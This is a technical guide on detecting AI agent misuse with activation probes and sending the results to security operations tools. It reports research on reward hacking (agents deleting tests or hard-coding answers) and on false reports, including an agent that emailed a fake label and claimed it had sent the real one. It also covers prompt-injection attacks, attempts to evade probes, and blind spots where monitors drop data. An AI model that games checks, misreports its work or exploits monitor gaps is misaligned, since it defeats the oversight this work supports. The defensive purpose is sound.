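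These results support pairing a probe with second-stage review by a text monitor, but they are too mixed to show that monitoring activations is generally more accurate than monitoring text. Much of Iris's advantage may come from its specialized training data.

Probe design also matters less if session-level alerts are enough. In Reflection's tests, a simpler probe that had no memory and scored each token separately caught 92.7% of harmful sessions at nearly the same false-positive rate, but only 83.3% of harmful chunks. A company could reasonably start with a simple probe.

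### Where the probe does worse

Text monitors did better than the Iris probe on isolated requests when false positives had to be rare. Reflection tested this with 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, both from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. With the thresholds from the 5% setting, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged only 2.9%. All three text monitors scored between 0.877 and 0.893 on partial AUROC, compared with 0.867 for Iris. Iris was trained on long agent sessions, which may explain the result. For a chatbot that mostly answers single questions, these figures are more relevant than the 93.1%.

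Reflection also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, had made 15,507 counted attempts to elicit 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 succeeded. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. Counting only the 87 unflagged successes lowers the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

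With monitoring, Shade still succeeded at least once on 16 of the 88 behaviours, down from 77 without it. A persistent attacker needs only one success, so this count is a better measure of the remaining risk than the 0.56% figure. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not test an attacker who adapts to the probe.

### What probes detect in a prompt injection

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is that year's main study of prompt injection. It tests whether a probe can detect that an agent has just read a planted instruction, which the paper calls exposure. An exposed agent has not necessarily been hijacked, since it may ignore the instruction and carry on with its task.

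The researchers ran eight open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. At each turn, a linear probe read the activations at a single token just before the model began to write. The correct label for a turn was "exposed" if the latest tool result contained an attack.

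AgentDojo's agent instructions, task types and attacks gave 92 usable combinations. The researchers trained the probes on eight of these and ran the strictest test on 16 others, in which the instructions, task type and attack were all new to the probe. AUROC on this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models. Even a probe trained on one combination reached 0.944 on GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each model, the researchers reported the layer that did best on this same test.

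The probes also performed well outside the benchmark. One trained on Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on attacks from two other benchmarks and 0.940 on a Chinese version of AgentDojo. On sessions generated by other models, it worked about as well as those models' own probes. This supports using a small open model as a canary for prompt injection.

Dong and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.956 or higher under what they call adaptive attacks. In one kind, a language model kept rewriting the planted text until it hijacked the agent, but did not try to lower the probe's score. The other kind added a sentence telling the model not to represent its awareness of the attack. Neither is a strong test of the probe against an attacker deliberately trying to evade it.

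For a SOC, the larger problem is that exposure is common but rarely leads to compromise. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the three most resistant models and 13.6% against the other five. Alerting on every exposure would be like alerting on every phishing email that reached an inbox. An exposure is worth recording, and it becomes urgent if the agent then opens a credential file or contacts an unfamiliar address.

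The study suggests a better immediate use for the score, which is to trigger an automatic precaution. Such a precaution can tolerate far more false positives than an analyst can. When the score exceeded 0.5, the researchers inserted a short warning against following injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. On the benchmark's hardest settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. On harmless tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's completion rate fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Inserting the warning at every turn reduced it to 82.4%.

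To learn what such a probe responds to, the researchers asked the models about 128 possible explanations and compared the answers with the probe scores. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was that a tool result contains a directive about how the model should respond. A coding agent reads many legitimate directives, such as a project's instructions for running its tests. A probe that reacts to directives in general could produce many false alarms there, so a buyer should test it on legitimate directives.

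### The weaker evidence on unprompted misbehaviour

Activations could be especially valuable for detecting when an agent exceeds its authority, but examples are hard to collect. Well-behaved models seldom produce them, and staging an example changes the behavior. Researchers have mostly studied two substitutes, cheating on tests and giving false reports.

Cheating on tests is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 sessions in which Qwen3-8B solved programming problems, sometimes by deleting tests or hard-coding the expected answers. A probe on the model's activations distinguished honest from cheating attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.987.

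Prompts encouraged the cheating, including one that told the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of 4,000 sessions contained a shortcut. Most of the cheating was also detectable from the finished files, without any activations. A simple classifier using features of the code and tests scored 0.985, and combining it with several activation probes raised the score to 0.997. A company with a coding agent should probably start with a rule that detects deleted or altered tests, then check how much a probe improves detection.

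Some versions of the probe transferred to new settings better than others. On a different set of programming problems with a built-in temptation to cheat, one version scored 0.917, while the version that had done best in the original tests scored only 0.634, not far above chance.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) reported that signs of reward hacking often appear in activations before they appear in the output, which would be useful for an inline monitor. But the study used one benchmark and a few model families. According to Jiang and colleagues, its labels recorded whether a session came from a hacking model or a control model, so the classifier could have learned differences between the models as well as signs of the behaviour.

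False reports are closer to something an agent does unprompted. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks that included a source of pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice from someone in authority, and checked each model's reports against the record of its actions. The models could always have answered honestly. One agent could not forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that file and told the user it had sent the printable label. The rate of misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

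The researchers then fed sessions from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 dishonest sessions (18.9%). It caught 21 at a rate of 2% and all 37 at 5%.

Those false-positive rates apply to each turn, and sessions in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest sessions of that length:

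1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

At 5% per turn, the figure would be about 56%. False alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a SOC could not work with figures close to these. The recall of 18.9% is uncertain because it is based on only 37 positive cases, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 34%. The probe read a second model's activations, so the result does not show whether the Gemini models' own activations would have revealed more.

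*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its own agents, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. This shows that OpenAI has confidence in probes as a first filter that takes little compute, but their recall on another company's agent would still have to be measured.

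### Questions to settle before accepting a monitor

A buyer should first establish which model's activations the monitor reads. Iris works only with Beam and the cyber policy it learned, so a company that runs another model needs a new probe. If a vendor offers the same probe to customers of several closed models, the probe is presumably reading a canary, and the vendor should show that the probe beats an ordinary text classifier.

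A builder also has to choose a layer, and there is no safe default. In Dong and colleagues' study, the best layer for detecting prompt injection was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and the 38th of 78 in GLM-5.2. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested probes for deception, flattery and high-stakes situations on a single small model. They found that the best layer and the best way of combining tokens depended on the behaviour and the data. Builders usually try several layers on validation data, then test the chosen layer on data not used to choose it.

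A buyer should also ask who wrote the policy behind the labels, what counted as a positive case and whether a person checked a sample. The definition of a positive case can matter a lot. Jiang and colleagues found that, where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 on attempted cheating, and most did worse than chance. A security team normally wants to know about failed attempts too. To check their labels, the researchers had a person, helped by a language model, review 305 sessions, and the review matched the labels in 97.0% of them.

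The harmless test traffic should resemble the buyer's own, because the rate of false alarms can vary with the kind of traffic. At a single threshold, Alfano and colleagues found that Iris flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the synthetic campaign, 6.9% of those from deployment data, and less than 1% of real users' ordinary coding sessions. Detection also depends on where the training data comes from. When Reflection trained the probe only on its synthetic campaign, the partial AUROC on deployment and vendor sessions was 0.698. Training on a similar number of chunks from all the sources raised it to 0.836.

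Some of the harmless examples should share surface features with the harmful ones. To test for flattery, Bajwa and Poesio included replies that agreed with a user who was right, so that a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would fail. For the coding agent, good candidates are authorised security tests, bug reports that quote attack code, and project files full of legitimate instructions.

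Finally, the buyer should ask for recall at a stated false-positive rate, and ask what the rate counts. A rate of 1% can refer to tokens, chunks, turns or sessions, which makes a large difference to the people who receive the alerts. AUROC alone is not enough, as the deception probe's 0.979 shows. The vendor should also provide the number of harmful cases behind the recall figure and a text monitor's results on the same sessions. The developer should have fixed the thresholds before looking at the test data. If the vendor cannot supply this, the buyer can run the monitor silently on its own sessions for a few weeks, include some staged attacks, and calculate the figures itself.

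## Getting scores out of the serving engine

Running a monitor on a self-hosted model's live traffic is harder than running it in a test, because a serving engine processes tokens from many users together and takes shortcuts that can leave the monitor with no data to read. By late 2026 several open-source tools handled parts of the job, although their developers had measured most of them only on small models. A company also has to decide which monitors may delay the agent and what should happen when a monitor can't keep up.

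### Tracing each activation to its session

An engine works in steps, and each step advances many requests at once. A step processes one token for a request the model is already answering, and some or all of the prompt for a new request. At each layer, the activations for the whole step form one table with a row per token, and nothing in a row shows which request the token belongs to. Requests join and leave between steps and the engine reuses their rows, so monitoring software has to work out which rows belong to which request at every step, as Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent*.

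It does this using the engine's schedule, which lists the requests in row order and gives, for each, the number of tokens already processed and the number in the current step. Each request's rows start right after those of the previous request. The position of a request's first token in the current step equals the number of tokens already processed, and any position at or past the prompt length belongs to the answer.

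Suppose that sessions A, B and C have prompts of 6, 10 and 2 tokens, and that A finishes after the first step. Counting rows and positions from zero:

| Step | Session | Already processed | In this step | Rows | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 (third token of the answer) |
| 1 | B | 4 | 3 | 1–3 | 4–6 (middle of the prompt) |
| 1 | C | 0 | 2 | 4–5 | 0–1 (whole prompt) |
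| 2 | B | 7 | 3 | 0–2 | 7–9 (end of the prompt) |
| 2 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 (first token of the answer) |

Row 0 holds A's token in step 1 and B's in step 2. Software that still treated row 0 as A's in step 2 would file part of B's prompt under A's session.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from this mistake in *Language Model Security Modules*. They built LMSM, a framework that runs monitors inside vLLM and withholds each answer until the required checks have finished. In one test, they made a monitor keep its state by row instead of by request and stopped it from clearing that state when a new request arrived. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. In 878 of those cases, the altered version released a response to a harmful prompt that the correct version had refused. They found no mix-ups in 37,488 runs with the correct version. In a SOC, the same bug would put the wrong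 account on an alert, and a responder might lock out an innocent developer while the hijacked session continued.

Even a correct mapping identifies only a request, which for an agent is usually one turn. The agent software sends a new request after each tool result, so the SOC can see the turns as one session only if the software attaches its own session ID to every request.

### How a monitor can miss tokens without an error

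The simple Python hook described earlier may never run in production. To save time, engines record a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replay it with a single command. Replay skips any Python code, including the hook. It also adds dummy tokens that a monitor has to ignore. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a step with 31 tokens uses a graph recorded for 32, so the engine adds one dummy token to fill the gap.

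Switching CUDA graphs off makes the hook work again but makes the engine much slower. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, the engine kept only 35–49% of its normal throughput. When they built the copying step into the graph instead, it kept at least 96%. Tests in *ProbeX*, a developer's open-source project, showed the same pattern. With one user, switching graphs off increased the time per output token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang, while copying inside the graph added almost no time.

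Prefix caching causes a less obvious gap. When a new prompt begins with text that the engine has recently processed, the engine reuses the stored results, so those tokens produce no new activations. vLLM does this in blocks of 16 tokens by default, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026). Caching saves a lot of computing for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every turn. On a workload where many prompts began with the same text, *ProbeX* found that monitors of tokens inside the prompt were 94.4% blind. Forcing the engine to recompute everything fixed this but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt was unaffected, because the engine always recomputes that token.

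Within one session the gap is manageable, because the monitor scored the earlier turns when they were new and can keep those scores. Text that the engine first processed in another session is harder to handle. If the company restarts a failed task, the new session may open with the same instructions and bug report, and a monitor that reads every token gets no activations for the planted instruction. The monitor then needs some way to carry over the earlier scores. A probe with a memory, such as Iris, also needs its memory as it stood at the end of the reused text.

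### Inline and asynchronous monitors in Undercurrent

In November 2026, the company Wrynx released Undercurrent, an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. The user supplies the probes, and a configuration file specifies which layers and token positions each probe reads and whether it runs inline or asynchronously.

An inline monitor runs between one token and the next, so its cost is easy to estimate:

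added time per step ≈ activations read × (copying time + monitor time)

By default, the engine waits until the monitor finishes. The user can instead set a limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose whether generation continues without a check (failing open) or the request ends (failing closed) when the monitor exceeds the limit or crashes. Failing closed is safer for a session that holds production credentials, but it means a monitor failure also stops the agent. At 10,000 sessions a day, a broken monitor that failed closed everywhere would end about 400 sessions an hour.

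Undercurrent also has a circuit breaker for monitors that keep failing. After five consecutive timeouts or crashes, counted across all requests, it logs a warning, sends a flag to the monitor's log output and returns the monitor to the default mode. Khatri says this is meant to avoid waiting for the timeout on every token. But the default mode has no time limit, so a slow monitor would seem to delay generation even more after the breaker trips, and the fail-closed setting would no longer apply. Teams should test this case before relying on the breaker.

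Inline monitoring has two further drawbacks on vLLM. While the engine waits for one session's monitor, every other request in the batch waits too, so Khatri recommends against timed waits when many users share the engine. The engine also checks for cancelled requests only between steps, so the model writes at least one more token after the monitor triggers a stop. The extra token rarely matters if the model is partway through a tool call, because the agent software cannot run the call until it is complete.

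When a monitor runs asynchronously, Undercurrent creates a separate queue for each request, which holds up to 32 activations by default. The monitor works through the queue in order while generation continues. If the queue fills up, Undercurrent discards the oldest activation, discards the newest, or makes generation wait, depending on the policy. When the request ends, the monitor has up to 30 seconds to process the remaining activations before it returns a verdict.

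Undercurrent exports results in two ways that suit a SIEM. One is a log file with one JSON record per line, which ordinary log collectors can read. The other is a webhook, which posts each record to a web address, retries if the delivery fails, and saves the record to a local file if the retries also fail. The webhook removes prompt text by default, which protects users' privacy but means an analyst will need another way to look up what the agent read.

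### What happens when a monitor is too slow

Khatri tested the queue policies with a monitor that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. Each queue held four activations, and each run produced 1,008 activations over 16 requests.

| Policy when the queue is full | Activations processed | Activations lost | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
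| No monitor, for comparison | – | – | 2.96 s |
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | 2.69 s |
| Make generation wait | 1,008 | 0 | 5.96 s |

Discarding data kept generation fast, but the monitor missed about half of the activations. Generation took slightly less time than with no monitor, though that difference is probably noise. Making generation wait for the monitor preserved all the activations but cut throughput by 53%.

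Simple arithmetic predicts the loss. Each request produced 63 activations. The monitor can process about 26 of them in 2.67 seconds, then the four left in the queue. It therefore processes 30 of 63, or 48%, almost exactly the share Khatri measured when the queue discarded the oldest activations. A team can do the same calculation for its own monitor before going live. A larger queue would help with short bursts, but a monitor that is always slower than the model will fill a queue of any size.

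Which tokens are discarded affects what the monitor can detect. Discarding the oldest tokens keeps the monitor close to what the agent is doing now, which is usually better for catching a dangerous tool call. Discarding the newest keeps the beginning of the answer. Neither suits a probe whose score depends on earlier tokens, because the missing tokens might include a refusal that should have lowered the score.

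These results show that the policies work as designed, but they provide little evidence of Undercurrent's overhead on a large model. Khatri ran the tests on a laptop CPU with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Any slowdown from normal monitors was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Eight small neural-network probes running inline took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model needed. On a GPU that produced a token every 10 milliseconds, the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 13%. Khatri makes no claim about GPU overhead.

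The vLLM version of Undercurrent is also experimental. It requires CUDA graphs to be off, so it probably has the large slowdown that *ProbeX* and Zhang and colleagues measured. Khatri has validated it only with a single model worker. For now it is better suited to a pilot than to a busy production engine.

### DMI-Lib, vLLM Hook and LMSM

Other tools solve the capture problem more efficiently, but they serve different purposes.

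*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that collects a model's internal data in bulk. It copies activations into a reserved area of GPU memory from inside the CUDA graph, then moves them to a database in the background. It added about 6% overhead on average in online serving at moderate load, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. It does not raise alerts and cannot stop a request. A security team could use it to gather training data for a probe, or to keep the activations of a few sensitive sessions for later investigation.

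When DMI-Lib produces data faster than the hardware can export it, the operator can either let DMI-Lib slow the model down or have it stop observing some requests. The operator can also name requests that it should keep observing for as long as possible, such as those from a service account with production access. DMI-Lib chooses which requests to skip before each step, so it may record a request in some steps and not in others. An investigator therefore can't assume that the record of a request is complete.

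IBM's vLLM Hook is a developer kit for reading or changing a model's internal state. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *vLLM Hook v1* that version 1 keeps CUDA graphs on by default, works with vLLM's standard server and adds only a small overhead, though they give no figure for the overhead. Yu and colleagues had found an earlier version unusable in live serving, with 10 to 15 times the normal wait for the first token. The project's repository, *vLLM.hook*, offers several ways to store the captured data, including on disk and in shared memory.

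One of the kit's examples closely matches the hijacked coding agent. A probe reads the last prompt token before the agent acts and estimates the probability that the next action will follow an injection from a tool result. Ko and colleagues present it as a demonstration and report no accuracy for it, so a team would have to train and test its own version.

LMSM is the closest of these tools to an enforcement system because it holds back each answer until the monitor has checked it. But it does not support splitting a model across several GPUs, which rules out the largest open models, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests.

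### What the Iris probe costs to run

The best figures for a large model come from Reflection's tests of the Iris Cyber Probe. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four GPUs with an agent workload. They ran the probe either on one of those four GPUs or on a fifth of its own. In both cases, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once:

| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on an extra GPU |
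|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of output throughput | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a complete response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

Sharing a GPU also raised the median time to the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With fewer users, the throughput loss varied but stayed below 8%.

The 0.6% figure leaves out the delay and the price of the extra GPU. Responses took 11% longer because tokens had to wait for their scores. The company would also be paying for five GPUs to do the work of four, so output per GPU would fall by about 20%, compared with 4.8% for sharing. Sharing is therefore the better default unless the engine has no spare capacity or several copies of the model can use the same extra GPU.

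Holding back tokens in this way is a useful compromise between the two modes. The engine keeps generating, so one slow score does not stall the whole batch, but no token reaches the user or the agent software unchecked.

### Choosing which monitors may stop the agent

Inline monitoring is worthwhile only where a few seconds matter and the monitor is reliable enough to act on its own. If an inline monitor with a 1% false-positive rate ran on every session, each of the company's 100 or so daily false alerts would cut short a harmless session, and developers would soon ask for the monitor to be removed. Most monitors should therefore run asynchronously and send their scores to the SOC.

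The stolen database password is a good candidate for an exception, since the theft could be over before an analyst opened the alert. The company could place an inline probe on the last prompt token of each turn, as in IBM's example, so that it would run once per turn instead of once per token. Prefix caching would not affect it. The probe should end a session only if its score is very high and the session can reach something valuable. At lower scores, it could trigger the automatic warning that Dong and colleagues tested, which does less harm than ending the session when the monitor is wrong.

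Another option is to delay the tool call instead of the model. The misuse probe runs asynchronously on every token, and the agent software checks that the scores have arrived before it runs a sensitive command. Routine commands, such as listing files, run without waiting. The company can also make this check fail closed, so that if the scores are missing, the agent cannot use the production password but can carry on with other work.

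### Reporting missing data to the SOC

If a monitor sends no alert, it may have scored the session and found nothing, or it may not have scored the session. An analyst who cannot tell these apart will tend to treat both as safe. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the harmful sessions it scores, but an overload leaves 10% of harmful sessions unscored. Its overall recall drops to 72%, and the alert queue does not show the drop.

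Monitors are most likely to fall behind when traffic is heavy, so an attacker with an account could try to overload them by sending many long requests.

LMSM handles missing data well. It counts the checks the policy requires for each request and records one of three outcomes: the checks were completed, generation ended before a check was due, or a check failed because data was missing. When Zhang and colleagues removed data from 416 requests, LMSM refused all of them instead of treating the missing data as a low score. An asynchronous monitor cannot refuse requests, but it can record the same three outcomes.

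The Undercurrent library counts every dropped activation, but it sends those counts to a separate metrics output, while scores and verdicts go to the log file or webhook. Metrics usually end up on a dashboard for the engineers who run the servers, so a team has to take the extra step of forwarding the counts to the SIEM as well. Otherwise, analysts won't know when the monitor has missed half of a session.

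The SOC needs this information for each session, because an average can hide a session that the monitor missed completely. A small gap in a routine session only needs to be recorded, but a large gap in a session with production access should trigger an alert, just as many SOCs raise an alert when an important server stops sending logs. If the company has kept the text, it can rerun the session through the model and score what the monitor missed. Scores close to the threshold may come out differently the second time, because the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues ran identical prompts twice under normal settings, 0.8–6.3% of the pairs received different decisions.

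## Turning scores into security events

A monitor that scores every token produces far more data than a SOC can use, so the company needs software that reduces each session's scores to a single event. The event should include enough context for an analyst to investigate and as little of the user's text as possible. Two open formats suit such an event, but the company must add a few fields of its own because neither format has one designed for a score from a model's internals.

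### Why a SIEM should not receive every score

Suppose the company's 10,000 daily sessions average 20,000 tokens, about the median length in Reflection's test set. One monitor then produces 200 million scores a day. With a time and several identifiers, each record might take 500 bytes:

| What the SIEM receives | Records a day | Data a day |
|---|---|---|
| A record for every token | 200 million | 100 GB |
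| A coverage record for every session | 10,000 | 5 MB |
| Events for flagged sessions | About 300 | 0.6 MB |

The last row assumes that the monitor flags 1% of sessions and that the software sends three 2-kilobyte records about each, one each when the event opens, changes and closes. The coverage records show whether the monitor scored the whole session. Sending only events and coverage records cuts the volume from 100 gigabytes to less than 6 megabytes a day, which can save a lot of money because many SIEM vendors charge by volume.

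The individual scores can go to ordinary storage, where they take 800 megabytes a day at four bytes each.

Sending every score would also clutter the alert queue. A planted instruction that keeps the score above the threshold for 80 tokens would raise 80 alerts about one problem.

### How to reduce the scores to one event

Suppose a prompt-injection probe with a threshold of 0.90 monitors the hijacked coding agent. Its score exceeds the threshold in three places:

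| Tokens | What the model is processing | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 6,212–6,291 | The planted instruction in the bug report | 0.97 |
| 6,340–6,371 | The end of the same instruction | 0.93 |
| 7,904–7,951 | The agent's plan, which repeats the instruction | 0.95 |

The software can turn these into one event as follows:

1. At the first crossing, token 6,212, it opens an event and sends it immediately. Waiting for the end of the session would give a more complete event, but the database password could be gone by then.
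2. It records the peak score, 0.97, and the token where the peak occurred.
3. It measures duration by counting the tokens above the threshold: 80 + 32 + 48 = 160. Seconds mean little for text that the model reads, because the engine can process hundreds of prompt tokens in one step.
4. It merges later crossings into the open event if they come from the same monitor and session. The third crossing therefore updates the event instead of raising a new alert.
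5. It closes the event when the session ends or after 30 minutes without a crossing.

Merging could hide a second attack in an event that an analyst has already dismissed. If the analyst closed the event before the new crossing, the update should therefore put it back in the queue.

The monitor can also flag the same planted instruction again when an agent resends its conversation and the engine no longer has the cached results. The software can detect the repeat by comparing hashes of the text, which are short fingerprints that change if the text does. Token positions are less reliable because agent software often shortens long conversations, which shifts everything after the cut.

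Khatri's library, Undercurrent, does only part of this work. After each activation, a probe can return a signal to continue, flag or abort, and it returns a verdict at the end of the request. But the library creates a new copy of the probe for every request, so a separate program has to merge the results across an agent's turns.

### A complete sample event

After the third crossing, the event might look like this:

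```json
{
  "event_id": "am-20261201-0042",
  "state": "updated",
  "first_seen": "2026-12-01T10:42:07.318Z",
  "last_seen": "2026-12-01T10:42:31.774Z",
  "session_id": "sess-48213",
  "trace_id": "9c1e5a70d2b84f6693ab07de51c4f82a",
  "span_id": "b7d4036ea91f5c28",
  "agent_id": "coding-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "service_account": "svc-coding-agent",
  "user": "u-5e0c91d7",
  "model": "open-coder-70b",
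  "model_version": "2026-10-14",
  "monitor": "injection-exposure-probe",
  "monitor_version": "1.4.0",
  "behaviour": "prompt_injection_exposure",
  "peak_score": 0.97,
  "threshold": 0.90,
  "first_token": 6212,
  "peak_token": 6255,
  "last_token": 7951,
  "tokens_above_threshold": 160,
  "source": "tool_result",
  "tokens_scored_percent": 100,
  "action": "logged",
  "text_ref": "session-store/48213/turn-4",
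  "text_hash": "41d8f07c9ab2e653"
}
```

**Event and times.** The `event_id` stays the same through every update, so the SIEM can replace the earlier version. The two times mark the first and last crossings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs and found that they never included timestamps and rarely recorded approvals.

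**Session and trace.** The `session_id` covers all the agent's turns. A trace is the record of one piece of work as it passes through several programs, and a span is one step in it. Here the `span_id` identifies the model call in which the score first crossed the threshold.

The **agent, account and user** need separate fields because the security response may differ for each, as it does in a prompt injection. The `user` value is a pseudonym.

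A new version of the model or the monitor can change the scores. If each event records both versions, an analyst who sees the number of alerts double overnight can check whether a release caused it.

The **behaviour** name should match what the probe learned to detect. This probe detects only exposure, so a label such as "agent hijacked" would be too strong.

**Score and threshold.** An analyst can interpret a peak score of 0.97 only by comparing it with the threshold, which may vary between monitors and between service accounts.

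**Position and source.** The token positions show an investigator where to look. The `source` field records whether the text at the first crossing came from a tool result, the user's message or the model's own output.

**Coverage.** A value below 100 in `tokens_scored_percent` warns that the monitor missed part of the session.

**Action.** This records what the monitor did, such as logging the event, inserting a warning, delaying a tool call or ending the request.

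The `text_ref` points to the relevant turn in a restricted store, and the hash lets an investigator confirm that the stored text has not changed.

### Where the event fits in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces, measurements and logs from software. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event called `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which is the closest fit for a monitor. The event has a required name field and optional fields for a numerical score, a label and an explanation. It should be attached to the span of the model call or, failing that, carry the response ID. An error field can record that the evaluation timed out, which is useful for tracking coverage.

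The event is meant for evaluating a model's output for "quality, accuracy, or other characteristics". An activation score fits that description loosely, and less well when the monitor reacts to text the model has read rather than written. The event has no field for the threshold, monitor version or token position, and nothing in it shows whether a score is based on activations or text.

The names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. In late August, they were still marked as in development and had no official release. A company that adopts them should record which version it uses.

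### Where it fits in OCSF

In 2022, Amazon Web Services and Splunk announced the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events. According to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, Splunk can convert incoming data to OCSF, and CrowdStrike's SIEM can read OCSF data.

The appropriate event type is Detection Finding, which OCSF uses for alerts from security products. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* documents that this type can mark a finding as created, updated or closed, which matches the stages of a merged event. The event also has fields for start and end times, severity and the action taken. The monitor's name and version go in the `analytic` object, which has a type for machine learning and a state for experimental detectors.

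OCSF has a set of fields for AI, called `ai_operation`, but none of them holds a monitor's score. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* says that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added the set. The fields identify the model and describe the conversation, including its ID and token counts. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a reference page generated from a development version of 1.9.0, shows that they apply to records of API calls, data access and running programs, but not to Detection Findings.

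The sample event would map to the two formats like this:

| Sample field | OpenTelemetry | OCSF Detection Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id`, `state` | Company's own field | `finding_info.uid`, `activity_id` |
| `first_seen`, `last_seen` | Event time; own field for the second | `start_time`, `end_time` |
| `session_id` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `unmapped` |
| `trace_id`, `span_id` | Built in | `unmapped` |
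| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | `unmapped` |
| `service_account` | Own field | `actor` |
| `user` | Own field | `unmapped` |
| `model`, `model_version` | `gen_ai.response.model`; own field for the version | `unmapped` |
| `monitor`, `monitor_version` | Own field | `finding_info.analytic` |
| `behaviour` | `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | `finding_info.title` |
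| `peak_score` | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | `unmapped` |
| `threshold`, token positions and count, `source`, coverage | Own field | `unmapped` |
| `action` | Own field | `action_id`, `disposition_id` |
| `text_ref`, `text_hash` | Own field | `evidences`, `unmapped` |

The `unmapped` object holds any fields the schema does not cover, but the team may have to write its own searches and rules for them.

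Putting the peak score in OCSF's `confidence_score` field would be a mistake. The field takes whole numbers, so 0.97 would become 97. An analyst would read that as near certainty, even though at most about 1% of the alerts are real at the rates assumed for the company. According to Tenzir, the related field `confidence_id` describes the accuracy of the detection rule, so for this monitor it should be "low" whatever the score.

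A shared format also doesn't make scores comparable. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that logs with the same structure do not necessarily mean the same thing. For example, two monitors can both write 0.97 to the same field, but if one flags sessions at 0.50 and the other at 0.99, only the first has flagged the session.

AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, so a standard field may come eventually. Until then, the company can send the OCSF version to its SIEM and the OpenTelemetry version to the engineers who run the agent, with the same event ID in both.

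### How Splunk connects AI risks to traces

Splunk's AI Security Monitoring feature already links security findings to traces. The findings come from Cisco AI Defense, a product that checks prompts and responses for risks such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. A software library intercepts the agent's model calls and adds the security event's ID, `gen_ai.security.event_id`, to the corresponding span. An engineer who opens the trace can see the finding beside the agent's other steps and go to the prompt or response involved. Splunk's *Monitor security risks* describes an overview page that counts detected and blocked risks by category.

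Cisco's findings are based on text, but the method would work equally well for activation scores. The coding-agent company could add its own event ID to the span where the score first crossed the threshold. The SIEM should still receive the full event, because many organisations keep only a sample of their traces.

Splunk's documentation describes the feature as an alpha release with no support commitment. The feature requires licences for both products and allows only one active Cisco integration at a time. The attribute is missing from the list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, so other tools may not recognize it.

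### What to leave out of the event

Raw activations should not be stored in a SIEM. At 6 kilobytes per token for one layer, activations for the 160 flagged tokens would add about a megabyte to a 2-kilobyte event, and an analyst could not read them. The model computes activations from the user's text, so someone who obtained them might be able to reconstruct parts of that text. For each activation, Undercurrent logs only the shape and number type.

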